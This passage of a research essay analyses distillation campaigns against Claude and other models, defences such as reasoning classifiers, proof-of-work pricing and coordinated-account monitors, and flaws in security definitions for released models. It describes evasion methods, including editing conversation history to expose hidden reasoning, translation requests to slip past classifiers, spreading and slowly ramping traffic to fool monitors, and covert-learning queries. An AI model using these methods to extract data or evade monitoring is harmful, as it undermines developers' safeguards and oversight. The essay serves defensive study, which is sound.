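| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The counts depend on how many accounts Anthropic has connected to a company. In an earlier letter to two US senators, Anthropic put Alibaba's exchanges from April to June at 28.8 million, through 25,000 accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. The September total is more than five times as high for a period that mostly overlaps. Either Alibaba's traffic rose sharply in July or Anthropic had found many more accounts by September.

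On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and describe DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million as misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

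China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. When the White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called them "pure slander", according to Lawfare.

### How much distillation explains

The public evidence of heavy use of American models is much stronger than the evidence of how much that use contributed to the Chinese models. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic's disclosures don't measure that contribution.

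Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Every Claude model on the list is also newer than the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, so data from them could only have gone into later versions. The advisory also says that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so that data could have affected only the last weeks of training.

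Answers copied in these quantities could greatly improve particular skills. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to turn ordinary open models into strong reasoners, and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times that number. But a set of exchanges totalling ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion that may be used in a modern model's main training. A developer needs its own data, chips and engineers for the rest of the training.

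American officials and commentators disagree about how much distillation matters. Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, says the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, calls distillation part of the reason for rapid Chinese progress, according to an article in Just Security. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote in April that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also thought their abilities might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Lawfare article argues that chip restrictions are the more effective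 tool against Chinese developers, citing a long delay to DeepSeek's V4.

The best way to settle this would be to train the same model with and without the disputed data. Anthropic has done part of such an experiment, described by 许 (2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in the programming test SWE-bench Verified. When trained only on summaries of that reasoning, it solved 71.8%. The article gives no score for the student before distillation, so we can tell how much better full reasoning works than summaries, but not how much distillation helps overall.

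### What Anthropic changed

These results explain why Anthropic's defences concentrate on reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the data that distillers obtain by about 90 to 99%. 许 describes three layers:

- New API accounts can no longer edit the history of a conversation, which attackers had done repeatedly to make Claude reveal hidden reasoning.
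- Classifiers block attempts to extract the reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language. Fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests trigger them.
- Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since September 24 they have had to pay for blocked requests.

Anthropic also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away requests for trillions of tokens, and that distillers will move to less protected models unless other companies do the same.

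The reduction is large, but it can only cover campaigns that Anthropic has detected. Some of what remains is still valuable. If a 99% cut applied evenly to a campaign the size of Alibaba's, about 1.5 million exchanges would be left, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used. The measures also protect the reasoning more than the final answers, which paying customers have to receive.

### Charging for what an answer reveals

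A more systematic approach is to make users do more computation the more they learn from the model's answers. Dziedzic and colleagues did this with proof of work, a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve and very little to check. The server sends a string, and the user has to find an ending that makes the string's hash, the output of a standard scrambling function, start with k zeros in binary. The only way to do this is trial and error, which takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server can always check the solution by computing a single hash.

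The server sets the puzzle's difficulty by estimating how much information the user has obtained. It uses an ensemble of models (250 for two of the datasets, 50 for a third), each trained on a different part of the developer's data. The estimate for a query is low when the models nearly all agree, because the answer then reveals little about any one part of the data, and high when they disagree. The models tend to disagree on unusual pictures, so the total rises faster for attackers who send them than for honest users.

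The server then compares the user's total cost with what an honest user would have reached after the same number of queries. The required time grows exponentially with the difference:

- puzzle time = aˣ, where x is the difference and a = 1.0075

Dziedzic and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. The table shows how many times longer each user took with the puzzles than without:

| User | Pictures sent | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Small photographs |
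|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | From the right task | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| MixMatch attacker | From the right task | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| Jacobian attacker | A few from the right task, plus altered versions | 1.24 | 7.7 | 1.35 |
| Knockoff attacker | From another dataset | 289 | 40 | 161 |
| DataFree attacker | Artificial | 19 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

The defence slows attackers who lack suitable pictures but barely slows one who has them. On the small photographs, the MixMatch attacker spent 163 seconds on queries and got a copy with 91.7% accuracy. The honest user spent 182 seconds because they asked slightly more questions. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that this attack is very effective, but say that collecting enough suitable pictures may not be feasible. For a language model, collecting suitable questions usually is feasible. Questions about programming or mathematics are easy to find,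 and an attacker who resells access, as in the campaigns against Claude, receives them from real customers.

Flat pricing doesn't solve the problem, because computation costs so little compared with what the answers are worth. If every question to a language model required a minute's work by one processor core, a campaign of 16 million exchanges would cost about $19,000 more, at the price Yang and colleagues used for their attack on TaylorMLP ($1.44 an hour for 20 cores). Every honest user would also have to wait a minute for each answer.

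Splitting a campaign among many accounts also weakens a price that rises with each account's total. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that the server could charge for each query without considering the user's history, but they left this for future work. This method would still depend on the attacker's individual queries looking different from honest ones.

### Watching for suspicious queries

Defences can act on the questions a user sends, the answers the developer returns, or the copy that appears afterwards, as *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) sets out. Defences that monitor the questions leave honest users' answers unchanged, but are difficult to apply because honest users ask questions similar to those used to copy a model. The Frontier Model Forum lists common methods of distillation, such as asking a model to explain its reasoning, criticise someone else's,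 or grade answers and justify the grade, and notes that people do all of these for harmless reasons too.

Monitoring accounts one at a time is nearly useless against a campaign spread across many accounts. The 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's letter about Alibaba averaged about 13 exchanges a day each over three months, which is no more than an ordinary customer might send. A monitor has to look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

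Khilar built a monitor and tested it on real conversations with a chatbot. Each week, the monitor represents every account by the topics of its queries, compares these with the previous month's traffic, and looks for accounts whose topics have shifted in the same direction. It raises an alarm if the most coordinated group stands out more than such groups did in earlier weeks. Khilar then added 50 attacking accounts, each sending as many queries as a typical user.

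When the attackers sent questions from standard training datasets, one version of the monitor detected them in 86 to 100% of the weeks reserved for the final test, with false alarms in about 2%. Mixing in ordinary questions defeated that version, but another still detected the campaign in 50 to 96% of weeks. No version detected attackers who sent only real users' questions, selected to include more of the useful ones. But small student models trained on the campaigns that escaped every detector gained at most 42% as much in maths as a student trained on an easily detected campaign.

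These rates are too optimistic for a large provider. Attackers made up 14 to 50% of the accounts in each test, whereas 50 attackers among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. At 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that both worked and kept false alarms rare. Attackers could also escape detection by increasing their traffic slowly until the monitor treated it as normal. When a few harmless accounts ran a standard maths test on the model, the monitor raised the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as for distillation.

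Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks, an honest group sends exactly the kind of queries that the attackers would send. A monitor that catches the attackers must also flag that group. If it may raise false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks, it can catch the attackers in at most a fraction α/π of the weeks in which they attack. With α at 1% and π at 5%, that is one week in five.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden can't take much if the monitor knows which accounts to watch. Khilar calculates that, over twelve weeks of 1,640 queries each, such an attacker could add only about 51 useful queries to the 290 or so that honest users would have sent anyway. But the monitor usually doesn't know which accounts to watch, so other clues are very valuable. When given 30% of the attacking accounts, which could be found through payment details, for example, Khilar's method recovered 96 to 100%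 of the full set, though only under favourable assumptions about thresholds and campaign size.

### Learning in front of an observer

Khilar's limit applies when attackers' queries have the same distribution as honest ones. A stronger result from cryptography covers queries that differ from honest ones in ways no monitor with realistic computing power can detect.

The idea comes from Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*. They imagine a biologist who has to run her experiments in public but wants to be the only one who learns from them. A covert learning algorithm has to satisfy two conditions:

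- *Completeness*: with high probability, the learner ends up with a model that is almost as accurate as the best one of the kind she is looking for.
- *Privacy*: an efficient program that sees only random examples of the function can produce a fake list of questions and answers that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real list.

Under the second condition, the observer gains only some random examples from watching. Covert learning is therefore worthwhile only for functions that are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen questions.

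A parity function is one of these. It has a secret string k of n bits, takes another string x, and outputs whether the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd or even. In Canetti and Karchmer's version, each bit of k is 1 with probability 1/√n, and each answer is wrong with the same probability. When n = 10,000, that probability is 1%. Recovering k from random questions is the *learning parity with noise* problem (LPN), a binary relative of learning with errors. Cryptographers believe that it takes more than polynomial time even at this low noise level. Recovering k is easy if the learner can choose the questions. To find the fifth bit, the learner asks about the string whose only 1 is in the fifth position, and repeats the question if the errors are random.

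That question gives the learner away, but a disguise is possible. Roughly, it works like this:

1. Ask many random questions and keep the answers.
2. Secretly pick a few of those questions and add them together, bit by bit, so that 1 + 1 = 0.
3. Flip a few randomly chosen bits of the result, and also flip the fifth bit.
4. Ask the resulting question, then subtract the answers to the questions picked in step 2.

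This leaves the fifth bit of k, sometimes with an error. The random flips matter only where k has a 1, and k has few 1s, so the result is right slightly more often than wrong. The learner repeats the procedure with fresh random choices and takes the majority result. The disguised question looks random to an observer who doesn't know which questions she picked, and distinguishing it from a random one would require solving LPN.

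Canetti and Karchmer proved that covert learning is possible for noisy parities if low-noise learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard, and they gave similar LPN-based algorithms for decision trees. They also showed that if an observer changes the answers, a learner who has some correct random examples can either learn a good model or notice the tampering and stop. This is relevant to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, which recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers but also says that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

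*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) shows that covert learning defeats one way of trying to prove the security of defences that watch the distribution of queries. The defence would let through only users whose queries look like random examples, and the proof would assume that the model is too hard to learn from such examples. Covert learning uses queries that look random but aren't, so an attacker can get past the monitor and still copy the model.

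Karchmer's theorem applies to models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. It shows that no efficient defence of this kind can both let honest users interact freely with such a model and stop every efficient attacker from copying it. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard even for attackers with subexponential time, which is longer than polynomial time but shorter than the time needed to try every possible key. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence is in use and can choose every question in advance.

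The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't provide an attack on language models. Decision trees are much simpler than language models, and the disguised questions are strings of random-looking bits, which a chatbot company could reject because none of its customers write like that. An equivalent attack on a chatbot would need hidden structure in questions that read like ordinary ones. Resellers can get a similar disguise without cryptography by passing on their customers' real requests.

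The owner of a released model usually sees no queries, because people run the model on their own machines. A permission scheme restores some contact between owner and user, but in the design by Cheng and colleagues the owner receives only the code h(x), which can hide the question completely. When it does, the owner can't estimate how much an answer reveals or look for accounts used to ask about similar topics. The owner can still count the permission tokens and charge for them, or refuse to issue more than a fixed number. That limit offers protection only if it is lower than the number of tokens a learner needs to copy the model.

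## What does the existing cost-bounded definition say, and does it cover distillation?

A scheme that works by slowing users down needs a guarantee about how much compute an attack takes. Cost-bounded security is a guarantee that holds only against attackers who use less than a stated amount of compute. The existing definition of this kind for released models is efficient-inference security, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025. It covers only attackers who use less compute on an answer than an honest user does. Distillation can take as much compute as millions of answers, so it can fall outside the definition. A scheme could therefore satisfy the definition and still be easy to replace with a student model that takes little compute to run.

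### Three games for a released model

Yang and colleagues define three security properties, each with its own game. In every game the challenger trains a model, generates the keys and releases W′, and the adversary then tries to produce something:

| Game | What the adversary receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | pk and W′ | Weights W* that are the same as the original W |
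| Efficient inference | pk, W′ and a random question x | An answer y* that is the same as the released model's answer y′ |
| Indistinguishability | pk, W′ and two sets of original weights, W₀ and W₁ | The number (0 or 1) of the set that W′ came from |

"The same" again means within the threshold. In the first two games, the adversary's advantage is its probability of winning. In the indistinguishability game, a blind guess wins half the time, so the advantage is 2 · |P(win) − 1/2|.

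Yang and colleagues suggest that recovering the weights should be hard even with unlimited compute, because training is random and the adversary doesn't know the training data. But the adversary has W′, which was made from W. If a developer released W unchanged, the adversary could win by handing it back. The adversary would also lose the game after recovering some working copies of the model. For example, reordering the units inside a layer and adjusting the next layer to match moves the weights far from W without changing any of the model's answers.

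The indistinguishability game is modelled on the one for encryption. The challenger trains W₀ and W₁ on the same data, checks that they differ, and releases one of them as W′. A scheme is secure if the adversary can't tell which one was released, meaning that W′ reveals nothing about the weights behind it.

Almost no usable scheme can offer that. A correct scheme gives the same answers as the original model, so the adversary can find a question that W₀ and W₁ answer differently, ask the released model, and see which answer matches. Once the adversary has found the question, this takes about three inferences. An encrypted message doesn't have this problem because nobody can use it without the secret key, whereas a released model has to work for anyone who holds it. A permission scheme might pass, since the adversary in this game gets no permission tokens. Any other scheme can pass only if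 the definition limits the adversary to very little compute, and Yang and colleagues don't specify that limit.

### Efficient-inference security in full

The efficient-inference game has seven steps:

1. W ← Train(D)
2. (pk, sk) ← KGen()
3. W′ ← Release(sk, W)
4. Draw a question x at random.
5. y′ ← Run′(pk, W′, x)
6. y* ← A(pk, W′, x)
7. The adversary A wins if Same(y*, y′).

A scheme is (D, t, ε)-efficient-inference-secure if every efficient adversary with computational cost t wins with probability at most ε, where ε is negligible and:

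- t < Cost(Run′, (pk, W′, x))

The right-hand side is the cost of honest inference on that question. Cost can be any measure of computation, though Yang and colleagues say it is usually running time. They assume that the scheme makes the cost of Run′ much higher than the cost of running the original weights, since otherwise there would be no slowdown to protect.

The definition limits t to exclude attackers with enough time to distil the released model. Quantisation still counts as a valid attack.

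Under the limit as written, even a tiny saving counts as a break. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the TaylorMLP version of Llama-3-8B took 30% less time per token with N = 6 than with N = 8 and was equally accurate on average. A user who leaves out the last two terms therefore wins the game if the threshold allows the slight change in output. A developer who wants to rule out only large savings can choose a smaller t, such as a tenth of the cost of honest inference.

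### Charging all the preparation to one answer

The adversary receives W′ and x together and has to answer a single question. If t covers everything the adversary does after receiving them, all its preparation has to fit within the limit for one answer.

Plain rounding can fit into that budget. For a single user, most of the time goes to reading memory. Rounding a 70-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 4 means reading 140 billion bytes once and writing 35 billion, which takes about as long as generating 1.25 tokens. If the rounded model then generates each token in 0.4 of the original time, an answer of T tokens takes:

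- 1.25 + 0.4 · T, compared with T for honest inference

The attack is quicker for any answer of three tokens or more. But it never succeeds if cost is counted in arithmetic operations, because rounding only the weights saves no multiplications. With a calibrated method such as GPTQ, calibrating on a sample of 100,000 tokens would by itself cost more than almost any single answer. So the remark that quantisation is a valid attack holds for plain rounding when cost means time, or when someone else has already done the rounding.

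Distillation far exceeds the budget. Even in the small, basic test by Libon and colleagues, the attackers had to query the teacher model 5,231 times.

Yang and colleagues don't discuss what this exclusion means for a developer. Suppose a scheme makes a 70-billion-parameter model take ten times as much compute to run, and nobody can undo the slowdown or compute the same answers with less. An attacker could still distil the model into a 7-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens. This would take about as much compute as 100 million slow answers of 1,000 tokens each, by the approximate formula for preparation cost. Each answer from the student would then take a hundredth of the compute of a slow one. If the student were good enough for its users, the slowdown would no longer protect the developer's business, but the scheme would still be efficient-inference-secure.

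Libon and colleagues count costs in almost the opposite way. They limit how many API queries and how many different prompts an attacker can use, and they treat all local computation as free, including training the student. They chose this because a provider can limit queries but can't control what people do on their own computers. Running a released teacher model is also local computation, so by their method every attack on it would cost nothing.

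Libon and colleagues also suggest a way of choosing a budget that a definition for released models could borrow. Antidistillation sampling makes the teacher less accurate, so honest users have to repeat some questions. They argue that an attacker should be allowed at least as many attempts per prompt as an honest user needs to get a correct answer. Like Yang and colleagues, they tie the attacker's budget to honest use, but over a whole collection of prompts. More generally, they recommend setting budgets by comparing what the attacker could afford with the cost of the next-best alternative, such as training a similar model from scratch. A budget of that size would cover distillation.

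### A student already inside the attacker

On another reading, the definition doesn't count preparation. It covers *every* adversary with running cost t, and an adversary is a program. One such program contains the weights of a trained student model and uses them to answer x. Its running cost is the cost of running the student, and the game doesn't include the work of training it.

Cryptographers know this problem well. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) describes it for hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short string called a hash. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find a collision, or two messages with the same hash. There are more messages than hashes, so collisions exist. A short program that prints one therefore exists too, but the hash function is safe because nobody knows how to write that program.

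Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, found the same gap in standard security definitions for widely used ciphers. Cryptographers had conjectured that breaking AES-128 takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, but Bernstein and Lange gave strong evidence that much faster attacks exist.

One of the attacks tries to distinguish AES output from random strings. It encrypts the numbers 0 and 1, adds a short fixed string to the result, applies the hash function MD5 and looks at the first bit. That bit is slightly more informative for some fixed strings than for others. The definition counts the time to run the attack with the best string, but not the time to find that string. With the search included, these attacks would take far more than the usual 2¹²⁸ operations, so they don't threaten AES users.

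Distillation is a real concern for the developer of a released model, because people can build good students with a realistic amount of compute. In the efficient-inference game, the dataset D is fixed and the adversary can be designed for it. The adversary could therefore contain a student distilled from an earlier model that the developer, or anyone with the same data, had trained on D. The challenger trains a new model for each game, so the adversary would win to the extent that the earlier model and the new one give the same answers. A real attacker could get a closer match by distilling the released model itself.

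Bernstein and Lange say that a definition should include every attack that is feasible and leave out those that aren't. Efficient-inference security fails on one side or the other:

- If t covers all the attacker's work, the definition leaves out distillation, which is feasible.
- If preparation is free, any scheme fails as soon as a good enough student exists, even one that would take more compute to find than training the original model did.

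Yang and colleagues evidently intend t to cover all the work, because they introduced the limit to exclude distillation. But the standard meaning of "every adversary" includes one that already has a trained student. To repair the definitions used for ciphers, Bernstein and Lange recommend counting the area of the hardware as well as the time it runs, and requiring that somebody can construct the attack. Counting area would include the memory that holds the student, but a small student needs less memory than the released model, so this wouldn't exclude it. Requiring a construction wouldn't exclude it either, since how to build a student is well known. A definition would have to count the work of preparation separately from the work of producing each answer.

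### When recovering the weights is an efficient attack

Yang and colleagues call efficient-inference security a stronger property than weight-recovery security, and give a proof that any scheme with the first also has the second. The proof works backwards. It supposes that some adversary A can recover the weights, and uses A to build an adversary B that wins the efficient-inference game:

1. B receives pk, W′ and x, and runs A on pk and W′ to get the weights W.
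2. B outputs Run(W, x).

Because the scheme is correct, this answer is the same as the released model's, so B wins whenever A does. (Strictly, A's weights are only close to the original, so the proof also needs close weights to give close answers.) But B counts only if it stays within its budget. The proof therefore assumes:

- Cost(Run′) ≫ Cost(Run) + Cost(A)

Recovering all the weights and running the fast model once has to take much less compute than a single honest inference. Without this assumption, the implication fails. For example, a developer could release a slow model that hides its weights, together with a copy of the original weights encrypted under a key so short that an attacker can find it with the compute of a thousand slow answers. An attacker limited to less compute than one slow answer can't find the key, so the scheme could still be efficient-inference-secure. But anyone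 willing to use the compute of a thousand slow answers can get the original weights.

The measured recovery times for TaylorMLP don't satisfy the assumption for short answers. The table shows how long an answer has to be before recovery followed by fast inference costs less than slow inference:

| Measure of cost | Recovery | Extra cost of each slow token | Break-even length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, N = 4 | 319 s | 0.103 s | 3,100 tokens |
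| Time, N = 8 | 319 s | 0.293 s | 1,100 tokens |
| Arithmetic, N = 8 | 1.4 billion operations | 23 billion operations | 1 token |

The first two rows combine Llama-2-7B's recovery time on a desktop processor with Llama-3-8B's speed on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. If an hour on the A100 cost twice as much as an hour on the desktop machine, the break-even length measured in money would be half that measured in time. "Much less" also requires more than breaking even. At N = 8, the attack would take half the time of honest inference only for an answer of about 2,400 tokens.

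The last row counts arithmetic for Llama-2-7B. Recovery takes one division per hidden weight, and each slow token takes 16 additional operations per hidden weight, so recovering every weight takes fewer operations than a single slow token adds.

Yang and colleagues use their proof to conclude that TaylorMLP also fails efficient-inference security. Given the times they measured, the proof supports this only for long answers. The conclusion also holds for short answers, however, because a user can collapse the Taylor series into a single matrix multiplication without recovering any weights. For Llama-2-7B, preparing that matrix takes about three million divisions, less than a ten-thousandth of the arithmetic for generating one token the slow way.

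### How close an answer has to be

Whether an attack wins depends on how the game compares y* with y′. The paper's only example is for weights, with a suggested threshold of 0.001 on a standard measure of distance between matrices. "The same" is much harder to define for written answers.

An exact match is too strict. If the teacher in the Canberra example answers twice, choosing its tokens at random, the two runs pick the same token with probability:

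- 0.867² + 0.117² + 0.016² ≈ 0.77

Over ten tokens like this one, the whole text matches about 7% of the time, so an attacker who ran the released model exactly as its developer intended would lose the game about 93% of the time.

Commercial models' answers still vary when the models always choose the most probable token, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the American AI developer Thinking Machines. The company sent one request 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. That order changes with the number of requests a server is handling at once. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism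 in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs also affect the output, and that the effect is worst in reasoning models, where a tiny difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

A test can allow for this noise and still be very strict. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way for customers to check that a company is running the model it promised. The checker runs a trusted copy with the same random seed, the number that determines all the random choices, and compares the tokens. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguishes a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. (Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random quantised output as more suspicious than a random honest one, is above 0.999.)

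If Same used a test like that, quantisation would almost never win the game for answers longer than a few hundred tokens. Yet Yang and colleagues count quantisation as a valid attack, and the difference would hardly matter to an attacker, since 4-bit copies are usually almost as accurate as the originals.

The scheme also limits how strict the test can be. The definition of correctness requires the released model's answer to match the original's with probability 1. Wang and colleagues compared TaylorMLP's answers with the original model's using ROUGE-1, which measures how many individual words two texts share. At N = 8, the score was about 0.9 out of 1. In one example, both models correctly reported that Michael Jackson's glove had sold for $420,000, but one called it "the Michael Jackson glove" and the other described it at greater length. A test that accepts TaylorMLP as correct has to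 allow differences like these, including in an attacker's answers.

For questions with a short final answer, the game could compare only the final answers. This would allow for different wording and reasoning, and it would count a good student as a successful attack. But a student that gets the right answer where the released model is wrong would still lose on that question, because the game compares y* with y′ rather than with the correct answer. Open-ended requests, such as writing an essay, have no final answer to compare. Judges could instead decide which text is better, as customers do, but the game would then no longer measure whether the attacker had copied anything.

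### What "negligible" means for one model

A looser test lets an attacker with little compute win more often without breaking anything. If every question has a yes-or-no answer, a program that always outputs "yes" wins about half the time using almost no compute. The definition of efficient-inference security doesn't correct for this, because it counts the whole probability of winning as the adversary's advantage.

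Small public models have the same effect on harder questions. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B solved 62.5% of a set of maths problems and Qwen3-1.7B solved 52.6% before any distillation. Both models must therefore be right, and so give the same final answer, on at least 15% of the problems. If Qwen3-8B were the released model, an attacker could win at least 15% of games on these problems by running Qwen3-1.7B.

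In its technical sense, "negligible" applies to probabilities that shrink as the security parameter grows. *A note on negligible functions* (Bellare, 1997) describes it as the formal version of "too small to matter". One released model gives only a single probability, so the technical term doesn't apply to it, though 15% is plainly not negligible in the ordinary sense.

Yang and colleagues suggest using the size of the model as the parameter. An attacker's chances would then have to fall faster than any fixed power of the size as models grew, and there is no obvious reason why they should. A larger model may be harder to imitate on difficult questions, but small models will still give the same answers to easy ones. Size also doesn't make TaylorMLP much harder to undo. Llama-2-13B has almost twice as many hidden weights as Llama-2-7B, and recovering them took 1.8 times as long.

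The alternative, *concrete security*, states actual numbers. Rogaway explains that it treats a system as good to the extent that reasonable adversaries get only a small advantage, rather than as simply secure or insecure, and that nobody has to define "reasonable" or "small" in general. In a typical claim, given by Bernstein and Lange, an attacker limited to 2¹⁰⁰ bit operations and 2⁵⁰ blocks of message should have a probability of at most 2⁻²⁰ of breaking a method of authenticating messages with AES.

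The notation (D, t, ε) can already express such numbers. For example, a developer could claim that no attacker who spends less than a tenth of the cost of honest inference will match more than 40% of the released model's final answers on a named set of questions. Others could then test the claim and compare the 40% with what existing small models achieve.

Yang and colleagues want proofs of such claims for future schemes, based on problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Rogaway recommends stating such proofs as explicit recipes that turn any known way of breaking the scheme into a known way of solving the hard problem. This avoids the difficulty with programs that exist but that nobody can write.

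It doesn't avoid the difficulty with distillation, because people know how to distill models. If the attacker's budget is large enough to build a student that wins the game, the recipe would turn ordinary distillation into a solution to the hard problem. Either the problem was never hard for someone with that much compute, or the proof is wrong. A proof of this kind is therefore possible only if the budget is too small for distillation, or if no student the attacker can build within the budget is good enough to win.

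## Does limiting time and authorised answers give a better definition?

A definition that covers distillation has to allow the attacker more work than a single answer takes. Extraction resistance, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2024 and revised in 2025, allows the attacker a stated amount of time and number of authorised answers. It is part of their design for OML (open-access, monetizable and loyal) models, which people run on their own machines with a permission token for each question. Extraction resistance covers distillation better than efficient-inference security does, but it does not account for how much compute the finished copy uses, and the theorems behind it prove less than they seem to.

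### The extraction game

Call the original model M and the released version M_oml. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker receives M_oml, with all its weights and code, and may get permission tokens for up to N questions.
2. The attacker outputs a free-standing model M′.
3. The challenger draws a new question x*, for which the attacker has no permission token.
4. The attacker wins if d(M′(x*), M(x*)) ≤ ε_utility.

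Here d measures the distance between two answers, and ε_utility is the largest error the scheme may introduce for honest users. A scheme is (t, N, ε)-extraction-resistant if every efficient attacker that runs in time t wins with probability at most ε. In a companion game, the attacker sees x* and has to forge a permission token for it.

In the efficient-inference game, the attacker sees the question and has to answer it for less than the cost of one honest inference. In the extraction game, the attacker has to finish M′ before the challenger draws the question. All the preparation counts towards t, which a developer can set high enough to cover distillation.

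If a definition limits both time and authorised answers, the limit on answers provides most of the protection. At 1,000 tokens per answer, a student model trained on 100 billion tokens would need 100 million authorised answers. If the owner authorises only a million, the attacker gets about 1% of that text. The owner can enforce this limit by counting the answers it authorises, but can't see how much compute an attacker uses.

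### Gaps in the definition

Cheng and colleagues don't discuss the following problems, most of which small changes to the game would fix.

The time limit applies to the attacker but not to M′. In the construction that Cheng and colleagues use for their main security proof, anyone can check a permission token with a public key. An attacker can therefore write a short program, M′, that contains M_oml and tries every possible permission token for each question until one passes. With 256-bit tokens, an answer could take 2²⁵⁶ attempts, but the attacker still wins because the game doesn't limit the number of attempts. The definition needs a limit on the compute that M′ uses for each answer.

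The game also uses ε_utility as both the error allowed for honest users and the attacker's tolerance. Cheng and colleagues say that their cryptographic constructions are exact for honest users, which makes ε_utility zero. The attacker then has to match M exactly, so a student whose probabilities differ from M's in the sixth decimal place loses. A less accurate scheme would have a larger ε_utility, making the attacker's task easier. The game needs a separate tolerance for the attacker, based on how good a copy has to be to be useful.

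Another problem is that N limits how many different questions a user can ask, but not how many answers they can collect. A permission token stays valid for its question, so a user can run the model on that question a hundred times and collect a hundred different answers. The user can also record the full output probabilities unless the scheme hides them, and a student model learns faster from these than from text.

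Finally, the game starts from a fixed model M, so "every attacker" includes a program that already contains M's weights. Yang and colleagues avoid this in their games by having the challenger train a new model each time.

### An attacker without limits

Cheng and colleagues prove that no OML scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited time and unlimited permissions. If there are finitely many possible questions, the attacker asks them all and stores the answers in a table. Otherwise, the attacker asks random questions and fits a model to the answers, and the error shrinks towards zero with more questions.

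The conclusion is right but matters little in practice, because there are too many questions to ask. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible questions of ten tokens each. The argument also applies to any model behind an API, not only to released models. An attacker who built the full table wouldn't win the game as written, because the challenger would have no new question to draw.

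### Hiding the permission check

Another of their theorems states that a secure OML scheme exists if indistinguishability obfuscation does. Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing except its answers. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) recounts how researchers proved this impossible in general and introduced a weaker property instead. An indistinguishability obfuscator has to meet two conditions:

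- The obfuscated program gives the same output as the original on every input.
- If two programs have the same size and always give the same output, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from.

For example, one program might compute x + x and another 2 · x. After obfuscation, nobody can tell which formula the programmer wrote. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) states the definition formally and lists candidate obfuscators intended to resist quantum computers.

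Cheng and colleagues start with the bare permission check, which runs M if the permission token is valid and outputs noise otherwise, then obfuscate the whole program. They argue that because obfuscation doesn't change the program's outputs, an attacker who gets a good answer to a new question must have forged a digital signature. The argument is sound unless the noise matches the right answer by luck.

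They argue against extraction by supposing that a procedure can strip the check from the obfuscated program. A second program could compute the same function but have the check thoroughly entangled with the model. Nobody could tell the two programs apart once both were obfuscated, so the procedure would have to work on the second one too. They say this is a contradiction.

But a procedure that works on both programs doesn't distinguish between them, so there is no contradiction yet. The proof also needs to show that nobody can extract M from the entangled program, which is the very claim being proved.

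An impractical obfuscator described in the 2025 paper illustrates this gap. It searches all programs of the same size as the original and outputs the alphabetically first one that computes the same function. It therefore turns any two equivalent programs of the same size into the same program, which satisfies the definition perfectly. But that program could be a plain copy of M with a removable check.

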